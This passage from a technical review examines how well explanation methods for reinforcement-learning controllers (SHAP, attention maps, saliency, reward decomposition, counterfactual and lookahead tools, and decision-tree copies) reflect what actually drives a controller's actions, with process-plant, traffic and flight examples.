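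Like Bekkemoen and Langseth's masks, SHAP needs a baseline. This is usually a background set of other states, and the scores then account for the difference between the action and the average action over that set. Suppose the cooling controller's weights are fixed and coolant flow is now 1.5. Flow contributes 0.37 against a baseline of zero, but only 0.02 against a normal value of 1.4. The same controller could therefore produce a display that shows coolant flow as the main cause or one that barely shows it. Operators mostly want to know why the controller is doing something unusual, so a background set drawn from normal operation seems a sensible choice, as long as the screen states it.

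### The dispute over attention

Language-processing researchers debated whether attention explains a model's output years before anyone proposed using it that way in control rooms. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested both conditions on networks that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

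For the agreement test, Jain and Wallace compared rankings of words on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Most of their networks were recurrent, so they mixed information from the surrounding words into each word's representation before the attention step. In these networks, average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Part of this higher agreement comes from holding the attention weights fixed when taking gradients, which ties the two measures closely together, as the cooling controller shows. But the simpler networks also showed higher agreement when attention was compared with the effect of deleting words, which has no such tie.

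For the other condition, they shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. They often found such weights. In one negative film review, the trained weights highlighted the word "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" produced the same prediction. The main exceptions were cases where a few words determined the output, such as medical notes that pointed to diabetes.

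The cooling controller's weights can also be changed without changing its command. Weights of 0.08 on temperature, 0.20 on flow and 0.72 on pressure still give a command of 0.45, but pressure is now the brightest input on the display. Temperature and pressure have similar values, so moving weight between them barely changes the command. The weight on flow, however, has to stay between about 0.19 and 0.25 or the command changes. In this example, searching for alternative weights identifies the input that matters to the command better than the original display did.

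Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights using components trained jointly with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text without showing that any network would produce the replacements. Finding a second explanation does not make the first one false, and it was unsurprising here because an average film review has around 179 words to weight and the weights had to reproduce only one number.

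They proposed four tests of their own, which anyone with a trained network can run.

- Replace the learned weights with equal ones and retrain. On two sets of news articles, accuracy barely changed (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them), so the network did not need attention and its map explains nothing. On the diabetes notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- Train the network several times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary anyway.
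- Give the learned weights to a much simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the trained weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights.
- Train a whole second network to give the same outputs with attention as different as possible.

In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter found complete networks with quite different weights and equally good predictions, though the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. The simple model usually performed poorly when given weights from these networks, scoring 0.700 on the film reviews. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that trained attention captures something real about which words matter, but that researchers should hesitate before treating it as the only faithful account of a decision.

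### What later work settled

Later work has mostly kept this middle position but emphasized experiments more. *There is More to Attention* (2025) repeats the view that attention can be an explanation without being *the* explanation. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes the field's shift from inspecting attention maps to testing whether they are causally reliable.

Experiments give good reasons to doubt that attention maps show what drove an action. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts studies in which researchers switched off single attention heads. Removing some heads with high average weights had almost no effect, while some that looked minor were critical. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models told not to use a particular word. The forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention when a model disobeyed and 0.012 when it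 obeyed, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The maps were practically the same, so an operator who had learned to recognise a normal map would not have noticed the failure.

There are also better ways to combine the layers of a transformer, a network built largely from stacked attention steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two that have become standard. Attention rollout multiplies the layers' tables of weights together, after averaging each table with one that passes every item through unchanged:

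rollout = product over layers of (A + I)/2

Here A is a layer's table of attention weights and I is the pass-through table. Rollout accounts for how inputs blend across layers, but it uses only the attention weights, so it would rank temperature first in the cooling controller. Relevance propagation also takes the values into account. It starts from the output and distributes it backwards through the attention steps and the rest of the network, keeping the total constant at each layer.

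It seems settled that a map of attention weights is a hypothesis about the controller, which someone can confirm only by intervening on that particular controller. Researchers have not shown that attention is generally faithful or generally useless, and they probably never will, because results vary so much between networks.

### What carries over to controllers

Most of this evidence comes from text and images, and some of it transfers better than the rest.

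The mixing problem also affects controllers that have a memory or exchange information between sensors before the attention step, because they have the same structure as the recurrent networks that did badly. An engineer who wants a readable display should apply attention to named measurements before the controller blends them. This makes the controller less flexible and may make it perform worse.

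Alternative weights are easier to find when there are many inputs and few outputs to reproduce. If a controller computes one valve command from 200 sensors, many different sets of weights could produce the same command. Fewer would work for a controller that sets 20 valves at once, because the same weights would have to reproduce all 20 commands.

The claim that two sets of weights are equally good explanations if they produce the same output transfers worst from text classifiers to controllers. Unlike a text classifier, a controller acts again a moment later on new readings. The two sets of cooling weights both give 0.45, but if temperature's value rises by 0.3 while the weights stay fixed, the command rises by 0.20 under the original weights and by only 0.02 under the alternative. That difference would matter a lot to an operator trying to anticipate the next action. A convincing rival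 explanation would have to match the controller over whole runs, which is closer to Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test than to overwriting weights at one instant.

The test with equal weights takes little effort and would suit any controller with an attention display. Itaya and colleagues ran a cruder test of this kind, in which inverting the action map ruined the agents' scores. It showed that the agents needed their attention maps, but not that each bright patch mattered.

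### Testing a story by changing the game

People can draw a false explanation from a map even when its numbers are correct. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They found 46 claims, 40 of which offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

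They also objected to how these maps are made. Blurring or greying out part of the screen creates an image that the game could never produce, and nobody knows how a network should respond to it. Process data have the same problem. If an engineer sets a column's pressure reading to zero and leaves every temperature at its running value, the policy receives a state that no working column has ever been in.

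Atrey and colleagues therefore altered the game itself, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move any object and let the game redraw the screen. They then tested three explanations with maps based on gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and agents are famously said to learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim at it. The tunnel was bright on the map, but the brightness depended on location, so the map was not evidence of a general habit of aiming at tunnels. If the agent had such a habit, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel when the experimenters shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when they moved the bricks left and grew when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

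In maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to find its way. The experimenters froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes hurt the agent's performance to different degrees, often because it died early, but the score's brightness on the map stayed close to its normal pattern. The agent depended on the score in some way, but the map did not show when that dependence hurt its play.

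The remaining claim was that the agent has learned to avoid enemies in Amidar, so they become brighter on the map as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, brightness had no meaningful relation to distance. Moving the enemies closer or further away also made almost no difference to their brightness, so people had apparently seen the pattern because they expected it.

The experiments covered one kind of agent in two games and did not include attention maps, although nine of the 46 claims relied on them. In each case the human interpretation failed, while the maps may well have shown correctly how the output changed when pixels changed. Operators will also interpret what they are shown, probably with less time to question their conclusions. If a traffic display highlights an aircraft, a controller will naturally conclude that the system has detected a conflict. Engineers could check this in a simulator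 by moving the aircraft onto a harmless course and seeing whether the highlight fades. They would need to interpret the result carefully, because moving one aircraft also changes its distance from all the others, and any of those changes might be the real reason the highlight faded.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what determined the action, and plausible if it agrees with what a person expects to see. Guo and colleagues carefully measured plausibility by comparing blur-based saliency maps of agents in six Atari games with a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict where expert players look.

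The correlation between the agents' attention and human gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after. During training, this similarity rose and fell with the game score (average correlation 0.81). The agents' attention therefore tended to become more human-like as they improved, so comparing it with human gaze could help a developer follow a training run.

Comparing an agent's attention map with where people look is a poor check on a single map. An untrained network's map already partly matches human attention, because both respond to striking features of the picture. A fully trained network's map still differs a good deal, and this is not necessarily a fault. People can remember how many lives they have left without looking, while an agent has to read the number off the screen. Guo and colleagues found that a Breakout agent trained to give great weight to distant rewards concentrated on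 the lives counter. Its map looks odd to a human player but may be quite accurate.

The worrying case for operators is a map that is plausible but unfaithful. If it highlights the gauge they would have checked anyway, they have no reason to look further. A faithful but implausible map is valuable because it may be the first sign that the controller is relying on something it shouldn't.

An explanation's faithfulness has to be tested on the controller itself. The usual test removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes, compared with removing inputs at random. *Transferring Visual Explainability* measures this separately from how well its explanations agree with the target explanation a user chose. Its highlighted image patches did better than random ones in all 40 comparisons. The results of such tests depend on how inputs are removed, so an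 explanation that ranks inputs by masking them will tend to do well on a test that also masks them. For a controller, it would make sense to remove inputs in ways that imitate real sensor faults, and to measure both the immediate action and the state of the process some minutes later.

### A flight controller

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, 2023) applies SHAP to a controller that moves the control surfaces of a simulated Cessna Citation jet and keeps learning during flight. The paper covers two manoeuvres that raise and lower the nose close to a stall, and one that rolls the aircraft while it flies partly sideways, at a sideslip angle of 13 degrees.

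When they plotted each input's SHAP value against the input, the points lay nearly on straight lines. This suggested that the network had learned something as simple as a conventional controller, a weighted sum of the readings. For the elevator, which pitches the nose up or down, it would be

elevator = resting position + c1·(pitch rate) + c2·(angle of attack) + c3·(pitch angle) + c4·(target pitch rate)

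where each c is the slope of one line. They then checked it, which few attribution studies do. They built this simple controller from the slopes, gave it the recorded flight data and compared its commands with those the real controller had issued.

The two matched closely for the rolling manoeuvre but not near the stall. In one case the rebuilt controller had the right pattern but the wrong values for much of the time, and in the other it missed a whole component of the elevator's movement. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen traced the failure to the controller's continued learning. Its weights had drifted by less than 8 per cent of the largest weight, but that was enough to change its behaviour. When they divided the flight into shorter pieces and analysed each separately, the match improved. The slopes came from the network, not from fitting the recorded commands, so the improvement supports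 their explanation.

The analysis that failed covered about 200 seconds of flight, so an explanation given to an operator can go out of date within minutes if the controller keeps learning during use. A controller with frozen weights would not have this problem.

One of their conclusions is doubtful. The target sideslip angle received a SHAP value of exactly zero, and they inferred that the controller held the angle without relying on the target. But the target was 13 degrees throughout, and the background samples came from the same stretch of flight. SHAP was therefore replacing 13 with 13, which gives a score of zero however the network uses the target. In the same way, if a plant's setpoint stayed the same for a week, a SHAP display would show it as irrelevant until someone changed it.

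The analysis also showed that the rudder responded to yaw rate, the speed at which the nose swings sideways, in a direction that would tend to increase it. The recorded yaw rate was growing slowly, and the designers had not included yaw rate in the reward. A control engineer could act on that finding before the aircraft flew. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen were writing for researchers and control engineers, not pilots.

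### A compressed-air controller

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, trained a controller for three compressors that supply air to a tool factory. They trained it in simulation, using about two weeks of measurements from the plant. On a representative day of factory data, the new controller used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed one. Its inputs are the air pressure, up to five demand forecasts at five-second intervals, and each compressor's current load.

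The researchers examined the policy in three ways. First, they swept the forecast from zero to well beyond the compressors' capacity at several fixed pressures. Output rose with demand and was higher when pressure was low, as it should be. They also averaged gradients over 800 random states and calculated SHAP values for 120 states against a background of 1,024.

Gradients and SHAP both ranked pressure first in every version of the system, but they disagreed about the lower-ranked inputs. In a version with three compressors and one forecast, the forecast's score was 0.99 times that of pressure under SHAP and 0.54 times under gradients. With three forecasts, SHAP ranked the load of one compressor (0.28) just above the nearest forecast (0.27), while gradients ranked it well below (0.08 against 0.32). Bezold and colleagues regard the overall agreement as robust evidence about what governs the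 policy. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods used randomly generated states, many of which the plant may never visit. The researchers also don't report removing the top-ranked inputs to see whether performance falls accordingly. The network also has a memory, and scores for the current inputs don't measure the influence of what it has carried over from earlier ones.

SHAP was most informative for single decisions. With pressure at its minimum and a forecast of no demand, pressure contributed +5.55 to the network's output and the forecast contributed −5.24, so the controller did very little. An operator who saw only the action might think the low pressure had not affected the controller's output. The signed scores show two large contributions that nearly cancel, which neither an attention map nor an unsigned saliency map could show.

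Bezold and colleagues also explained a controller that had barely begun training. The attributions ranked one compressor's load as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They conclude that attributions are meaningful only once the policy is competent. But it seems at least as likely that the policy really was responding to the compressor's load, and that the chart correctly described a bad controller. Anyone who discards attributions because they look physically wrong keeps only the plausible ones, and will throw away charts that could have exposed a fault.

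### Inputs the controller never receives

Attention weights and attributions are assigned only to the controller's inputs, so a chart of them leaves out anything else that matters to the process. The compressed-air controller has no information about shift schedules or which machines are in use, and Bezold and colleagues suggest adding both. Without this information, a chart made ten minutes before the end of a shift will attribute the controller's action to pressure and forecast demand. The chart may be faithful even if the controller is about to produce air that nobody will use.

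An input can also receive a high score because it reflects a cause that is missing from the controller's inputs. If the factory's demand follows the shifts, the forecast will partly reflect that pattern and receive a high score. The operator may then believe that the controller accounts for the shifts, which is true only while the usual pattern holds.

Even an accurate attribution looks the same whether a column's level is really low or a faulty sensor is reading low. It still shows the operator which instrument to check, but the check has to use something outside the controller, such as a second gauge or a colleague standing next to the column.

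## What do explanations of goals, alternatives and consequences add?

Suppose the operator of the distillation column has confirmed on a second gauge that the level is low. The controller is still closing the steam valve faster than any operator would, and the operator has to decide whether to let it. The controller may be giving up production to protect the level. Closing the valve more slowly might work just as well, or the level might be about to recover anyway. To decide, the operator needs to know what the controller is aiming at and what will happen next, which a map of inputs does not show.

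Researchers have tried to explain a controller's actions by splitting the predicted reward by goal, comparing an action with an alternative, simulating the next few steps, or fitting readable rules to the network. Several of these methods need a simulator of the process, so their explanations can be no better than the simulator.

### Splitting the reward by goal

Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning estimate how much reward will follow each possible action. This estimate is the Q-value, written Q(s,a) for action a in state s. It adds up all the future rewards, usually giving later ones less weight. A single Q-value can show that the controller prefers an action, but not why.

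Reward decomposition splits this number into the goals that make it up. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, did this for an agent in a simple strategy game. They gave it six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, and trained a separate network to predict each. The agent adds the predictions and takes the action with the highest total:

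Q(s,a) = Σc Qc(s,a)

Here c runs over the goals. A display draws one bar per goal for each action, so a person can see the trade-off. In an invented version for the distillation column, all the rewards are penalties, and the controller compares two ways of closing the steam valve:

| Goal | Close fast | Close slowly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the level in its band | −1.0 | −6.0 | +5.0 |
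| Use little steam | −2.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| Maintain production | −5.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Spare the valve | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Total | −9.5 | −11.5 | +2.0 |

The controller closes the valve fast because it predicts that this will protect the level, even though it predicts a loss of production. An operator who knows an urgent order is waiting might reasonably disagree with that trade-off. An attention map could have shown the level as the brightest input without showing the predicted loss of production.

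The last column is a reward difference explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes it and a shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation, which gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the table, the level alone is enough, because its advantage of 5 is more than the disadvantages of 3 and 1 combined. This message is quick to read, but a screen that showed only the level would hide the lost production.

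A trained agent can accept a small loss on one goal for a much larger gain on another. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports scores for a game agent with one reward for dealing with a gopher and another for the ground. Moving left scored 0.882 for the gopher and 0.683 for the ground, while moving left and firing scored 0.486 and 0.73. The agent chose to move left, giving up 0.047 on the ground to gain 0.396 on the gopher.

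When a controller picks the action with the highest total, the bars are faithful to the choice because they are exact parts of that total. Some controllers instead pick actions using an output separate from the value estimate. The bars then show only what the value estimate predicts, which may differ from what drove the action.

Bars can accurately show why an agent chose an action and still mispredict what will happen. Anderson and colleagues' agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, even for many actions that attacked enemies. Yet once trained, it appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no other option. They traced this "paranoia" to training, when the agent sometimes tried random actions and learned to predict the damage they caused. A valve controller trained the same way might show a tall bar for overpressure even when there was no real danger of it.

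A short safety bar can also mislead operators into thinking that no danger is coming, because the controller gives less weight to later rewards and penalties. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for a simulated system of four water tanks. It acts every 20 seconds and multiplies the weight of future rewards by 0.9 at each step. A penalty 22 steps away, or just over seven minutes, therefore counts for only about a tenth of its size. The bar could be short even when danger is ten minutes away.

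Reward decomposition needs a reward that is a sum of separate goals. If production counts only when the level is safe, the two goals do not simply add up, and the bars have no clear meaning. Designers usually make the split before training. The extra outputs need not harm learning. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found comparable learning with and without the split in a driving simulation. Once the controller is trained, the bars take little longer to compute than the action.

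Kim and colleagues explain an existing controller without retraining it. A language model rewrites the code of the reward function to return each part of the reward separately, and a simulator then runs the policy forward and records the parts. They can also split the prediction by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) does this too, but by changing what the agent learns to predict. Splitting by time suits the four tanks because each pump affects more than one tank, so a level sometimes moves away from its target before moving towards it. An operator could easily mistake this for a fault. The split showed that the controller first reduced the error in one tank and later the errors in both. The method needs a simulation model, however, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may not be available in real applications.

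### Comparing the action with an alternative

An operator who objects to an action usually has another one in mind. A contrastive explanation explains why the controller chose one action over a named alternative, so its value depends heavily on which alternative the software selects for the comparison.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use the controller's second choice by default. Their example is a simulated car on a motorway. At each moment the software forces the car to take the second-best action once, lets the normal policy drive for the next few steps, and then resets the simulator and continues with the action the policy really chose. The viewer sees the two paths together over seven steps. To find the moments most worth showing, the software compares the predicted value V of the two end states:

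importance = |V(end of chosen path) − V(end of alternative path)|

Amitai and colleagues' method can also show reward bars for both actions beside the paths, so viewers see the rewards the controller predicted as well as what happened in simulation.

The controller's second choice is a natural alternative when there are only five actions, as there are for this car. It would be much less useful for a valve. If the controller closes the valve by 5 per cent and its second choice was 4 per cent, comparing the two does not help an operator who wants to leave the valve alone. Forcing the alternative for only one step is also a problem, because the policy takes over again at the next step and may undo the change. The result shows the effect of a brief lapse, whereas an operator who intervenes may stay in control for several minutes.

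Kim and colleagues deal with both problems by letting the user describe the alternative and keeping it in place for a period. A user can ask what would happen if one pump stayed at 2.5 volts for 200 seconds, or if a simple on-off controller replaced the learned one. A user can also ask for more cautious behaviour. The software then smooths the recorded pump settings:

new setting(t) = new setting(t−1) + α × [recorded setting(t) − new setting(t−1)]

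A small α, such as 0.3, makes the pump setting change gradually. This only approximates a cautious controller, because the recorded settings come from the original run and the imaginary controller does not react to the water levels that its slower changes would produce.

One of their examples shows how useful a comparison can be. When a level moved the wrong way at first, they simulated the opposite pump behaviour. This immediately eased the problem in the first tank, but it worsened the problem in the second and made overall control worse. The odd movement was a trade-off of controlling both tanks together. An operator who saw only the first tank might well have intervened and made overall control worse.

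Kim and colleagues' system uses language models to interpret a question and write the answer. The best model matched 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions to the right kind of analysis. The researchers wrote those questions and judged the quality of the explanations themselves, so the figure does not measure how well the system would handle a hurried question from a control room.

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, also start from the user's question, such as why the agent moves up and then right instead of right and then up. They add a bonus for the suggested actions to the values the agent has learned:

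Q_alternative(s,a) = Q_learned(s,a) + Q_question(s,a)

The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the present state. The software simulates both policies, translates the results into terms such as "in the forest" or "next to a trap", and reports only the consequences that differ. If no model of the environment is available, a separate network can learn one. Because the alternative policy still contains the learned values, it may depart from the user's suggestion where another action would earn more reward, so the answer may describe a better plan than the one the user asked about. The software also has to train a new set of values for each question, which would be hard when an operator needs an answer quickly, such as while a valve is closing.

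When actions vary continuously, another approach is to search for the smallest change that would have led to a better result. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this to insulin doses, searching for a sequence of doses close to the original that would have controlled blood glucose better. The search can include constraints such as a doctor's prescription. Such comparisons seem best suited to review after a shift.

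The moments that designers select can also make comparisons misleading. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) tested alternatives to runs by an agent that swings a jointed arm. For a run chosen by an older measure of importance, several alternatives reached the goal sooner than the agent. The paper calls this a "confusing or incorrect explanation" and recommends a measure that picked a run where every alternative was worse. That measure makes sense for demonstrating good behaviour, but an operator supervising a controller most needs to see the moments when an alternative is better. A display that filtered out those moments would make the controller look right every time.

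Some contrastive methods work without a simulator. In *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), Zuo, Khan and colleagues train a network to produce a separate saliency map for each possible action, so a person can compare what favours the chosen action with what favours another. In Super Mario Bros, the map for moving left highlighted a dangerous plant. When they removed the plant from the picture, the agent jumped right instead. The network needs training for each controller, with access to the controller's gradients, but afterwards produces maps directly. Across six games and simulations, the controller chose the same action in 88 to nearly 100 per cent of cases when shown only the highlighted parts.

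Other methods generate a state in which the controller would have acted differently. Saulières shows an example from Ms. Pac-Man in which the generated picture supposedly contains the reason for a different move but is missing Ms. Pac-Man herself. A state generated for a chemical plant might similarly show high flow through a closed valve. An operator would probably notice that error but could miss a combination of pressure and temperature that is just outside what is physically possible.

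### Simulating the next steps

A lookahead explanation shows what the controller is likely to do next and the predicted result. The software copies the current state into a simulator, applies the policy's action, gives the policy the resulting state and repeats. The operator can use this to decide whether to intervene, since it shows whether the level is expected to recover.

Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, built a lookahead tool called SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree) for a traffic-signal controller. Every five seconds, the controller recommends one of four signal phases for a simulated four-way junction, based on 21 numbers describing the current signal and the traffic near the stop lines. A human operator is meant to decide whether to follow each recommendation. The controller's reward depends on the change in the total time vehicles have spent waiting.

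At each decision, SPOT builds a tree of possible futures:

1. It draws 100 actions at random according to the policy's probabilities and counts how often each one comes up.
2. It simulates each action that came up at least once, which gives up to four new states.
3. It repeats this from every new state until the tree is three levels deep, or about 15 seconds ahead.
4. It follows the most frequent action at each level to get the likely future. For the main alternative, it starts with the second most frequent action and then follows the most frequent ones.
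5. It tracks six quantities along each path, including rewards, queue lengths and the policy's confidence, and labels each trend as rising, falling or flat.
6. It discards weak trends, and each remaining comparison adds a vote for the recommended action or the alternative.

A high score produces the label TRUST, an intermediate score produces WATCH, and a strongly negative score produces INTERVENE. The operator sees the label with a short paragraph giving the main reasons and, when the label is INTERVENE, the signal phase that SPOT recommends.

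To test SPOT, Gozlan and Goldman placed a stationary vehicle in the northbound lane for ten minutes, starting 600 seconds into a simulation. The vehicle was upstream of the sensors, so the queue behind it never appeared in the controller's inputs and the lane looked lightly used. Ten seconds after the blockage began, the controller strongly favoured its current phase. SPOT displayed INTERVENE and recommended another phase, because vehicles waited less under that phase in the simulated future. Shapley scores for the same decision showed which readings drove the controller's choice. The choice looked reasonable given those readings, and the scores gave no sign of a problem.

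### Was the blockage already in the simulator?

Gozlan and Goldman conclude that SPOT can reveal problems that the sensors miss by detecting their later effects. This depends on whether the simulator used to build the tree contained the stationary vehicle, which they imply but do not state. They write that the blocked lane appears to have light traffic at every level of the tree because the sensors cannot detect the queue, and that SPOT captures the blockage's downstream effects, which would not occur in a simulator without the vehicle.

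If the simulator contained the vehicle, SPOT had information that was unavailable to the controller, its sensors and the Shapley scores, which makes the comparison with those scores unfair. If the simulator did not contain it, the INTERVENE label was unrelated to the blockage. In a real city or plant, engineers start the simulator from sensor readings and whatever else they know. A stalled car that no sensor detects would be missing from the simulator too, and the simulated traffic would flow freely through that spot.

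The timing is another reason for caution, because only a few vehicles could have queued in ten seconds and the tree covered only the next 15 seconds. Gozlan and Goldman report no matching run without the blockage, so SPOT might have displayed INTERVENE at that moment anyway. They also do not report how often it displays INTERVENE in ordinary traffic or whether following its advice reduced waiting. Four minutes later, with the lane still blocked, SPOT displayed TRUST. The controller's phase may well have been the best available by then, but an operator could easily take the label to mean that nothing was wrong at the junction.

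Some limits come from the design of the tree. The software simulates each action once, so the tree includes several actions the policy might choose but only one version of the traffic that follows each. The alternatives can also disappear when the policy strongly favours one action. If it gives that action a probability of 99.9 per cent, there is about a 90 per cent chance that all 100 samples will be that action and SPOT will have nothing to compare it with. An operator who doubted the choice would then get no help. Simulating every available action once would keep the alternatives in the tree.

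Gozlan and Goldman prove that, with enough samples, the most frequent action will be the one the policy prefers. The tree then represents the policy's preferences, but the simulated future may still be wrong.

They give no computing time. A full tree with four actions and three levels needs 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated steps, all within the five seconds before the next decision. That may be manageable for one junction, but six levels would need 5,460 steps, and three levels with 20 actions would need 8,420. To look ten minutes ahead, the software would have to follow a few paths and ignore the rest. Saulières describes a method that summarises the possible futures as a best case, a worst case and a most probable case, which an operator could probably read faster than a tree.

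Gozlan and Goldman have demonstrated SPOT once, at one simulated junction. No operator has used it in a study, though they plan user studies. The demonstration is reasonable evidence that looking ahead can reveal what a map of current inputs cannot, but it does not show that this would work when the model is missing the same information that the sensors are missing.

### A combined explanation for air traffic

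*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, a 2025 conference chapter, aims to combine a flight's trajectory, reward decomposition and saliency. No air traffic controllers used or assessed the result, and the task is far simpler than their work. A single aircraft crosses a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, with one circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, the agent turns the aircraft five degrees left or right, or keeps its heading.

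Besides a plot of the aircraft's path, the chapter provides a table of the reward terms used in training, such as penalties of 200 points for the no-fly zone and 2 points for moving away from the target. The table shows what the designers rewarded, but not how much of each reward the agent expected from turning left or right at a given moment. Reward decomposition, which the introduction lists among the planned improvements, would add this information.

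The saliency map measures how much the highest Q-value changes with each input. The zone's coordinates are brightest while the aircraft passes the zone, and the target becomes brightest afterwards. The paper interprets this as the agent shifting its priority from safety to its goal. But in the set-up as described, the zone is always in the same place. If so, the network never learned what happens when the zone's coordinates change, and its sensitivity to them may be little more than an accident of training. The map also shows which inputs affect the predicted reward, and these may not affect the choice of heading. An input that raised the Q-values of all three headings equally would be bright without changing which way the aircraft turned.

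### Replacing the network with readable rules

Engineers can also fit a decision tree or a short list of rules to the controller's behaviour. They run the controller, record thousands of states and actions, and train the tree to predict the action from the state. A resulting rule might be "if the level is below 40 per cent and falling, close the steam valve fast". Saulières lists 17 studies that copy policies into decision trees, including one for emergency control of power grids and one for keeping aircraft apart.

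Engineers can make a copy from recorded behaviour alone, without a simulator or access to the controller's training. They fit the copy in advance, and looking up a rule during operation is almost instant. Operators can also study the rules during their own training.

The trouble is that the copy and the controller can disagree. Engineers usually measure this as the share of recorded states in which both choose the same action:

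fidelity = (number of states where copy and controller agree) / (number of states tested)

If a controller acts every five seconds, it makes 720 decisions an hour, so a copy with 99 per cent fidelity would be wrong about seven times an hour. The errors may cluster in unusual conditions, because most of the recorded states come from ordinary operation. The flight controller rebuilt from SHAP slopes was a copy of this kind, and it failed near a stall, where a pilot would need it most.

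A copy can also choose the same action as the controller for a different reason. If two thermometers normally give the same reading, the copy may use one while the controller uses the other. The copy and the controller will then choose the same actions until a thermometer fails, when the displayed rule will send the operator to the wrong instrument. Operators could be protected from open disagreements by running the copy beside the controller and hiding its rule whenever their actions differ, but this check would miss a difference in reasons while the actions still match.

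A larger tree can match the network more closely, but it is harder to read. A tree four yes-or-no questions deep has at most 16 endings, while one 12 questions deep can have 4,096. Describing only how the controller differs from something the operator already knows can keep the rules short. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compares complete descriptions of a policy with contrastive ones, which refer the reader to a familiar policy wherever the two agree. A plant that replaced manual control with an AI controller could list only the conditions in which the controller departs from the old operating procedure.

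The surest way to prevent disagreement between the explanation and the controller is to let the readable rules control the process. The explanation is then exact because the rules are the policy. Saulières lists many methods for learning such policies directly, including one that expresses a traffic-signal policy as an equation. Zuo and colleagues warn that readable policies often perform worse than neural networks and may not be able to represent complex behaviour. Whether this loss matters depends on the process. Bainbridge argues for methods that operators can follow, even if they are less efficient, and her argument applies directly here.

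### What the controller's confidence means

Many policies give each action a probability, which a display could easily present as confidence. Every SPOT summary includes an indication of confidence. A figure of 95 per cent usually means only that the policy would choose the action 95 times out of 100 if it picked at random according to these probabilities, but an operator who reads "95 per cent confident" will naturally think that the action has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

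For a controller that produces Q-values instead of probabilities, Gozlan and Goldman convert them with softmax, the function that also produces attention weights. The result then depends on the units of the reward. For the steam valve, the totals were −9.5 for closing it fast and −11.5 for closing it slowly:

| Scale of the rewards | Close fast | Close slowly | "Confidence" in closing fast |
|---|---|---|---|
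| As in the first table | −9.5 | −11.5 | 88% |
| Every reward divided by ten | −0.95 | −1.15 | 55% |
| Every reward multiplied by ten | −95 | −115 | over 99.99% |

All three controllers choose the same action for the same reasons. A designer could make the display show low confidence or near certainty just by changing the units.

A low probability doesn't necessarily signal a problem either. Zuo and colleagues note that the actions an agent rejects are sometimes only slightly less probable than the one it chooses. If an aircraft can pass a storm equally safely on the left or the right, a good policy may give each heading a probability of 50 per cent, and neither would be an error. If a policy gives four signal phases equal probability, the action that comes up most often in SPOT's samples will differ from the policy's nominal favourite about three-quarters of the time, even though nothing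 is wrong.

A high probability can be more dangerous than a low one. A policy computes its probabilities from the readings it receives, so a false reading can lead it to assign a high probability to the wrong action. At the blocked junction, the controller strongly favoured its current phase while its sensors did not detect the stationary vehicle. A network may also assign a high probability to an action in conditions absent from its training.

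Engineers can check whether confidence is related to error by recording many decisions, grouping them by the displayed probability and counting how often each group led to a bad outcome, such as the column's level leaving its band. If decisions displayed at 90 per cent went wrong a tenth of the time, the number would mean what operators expect. Engineers would have to repeat the check for unusual conditions, since a number that is reliable in normal operation may not be during a fault.

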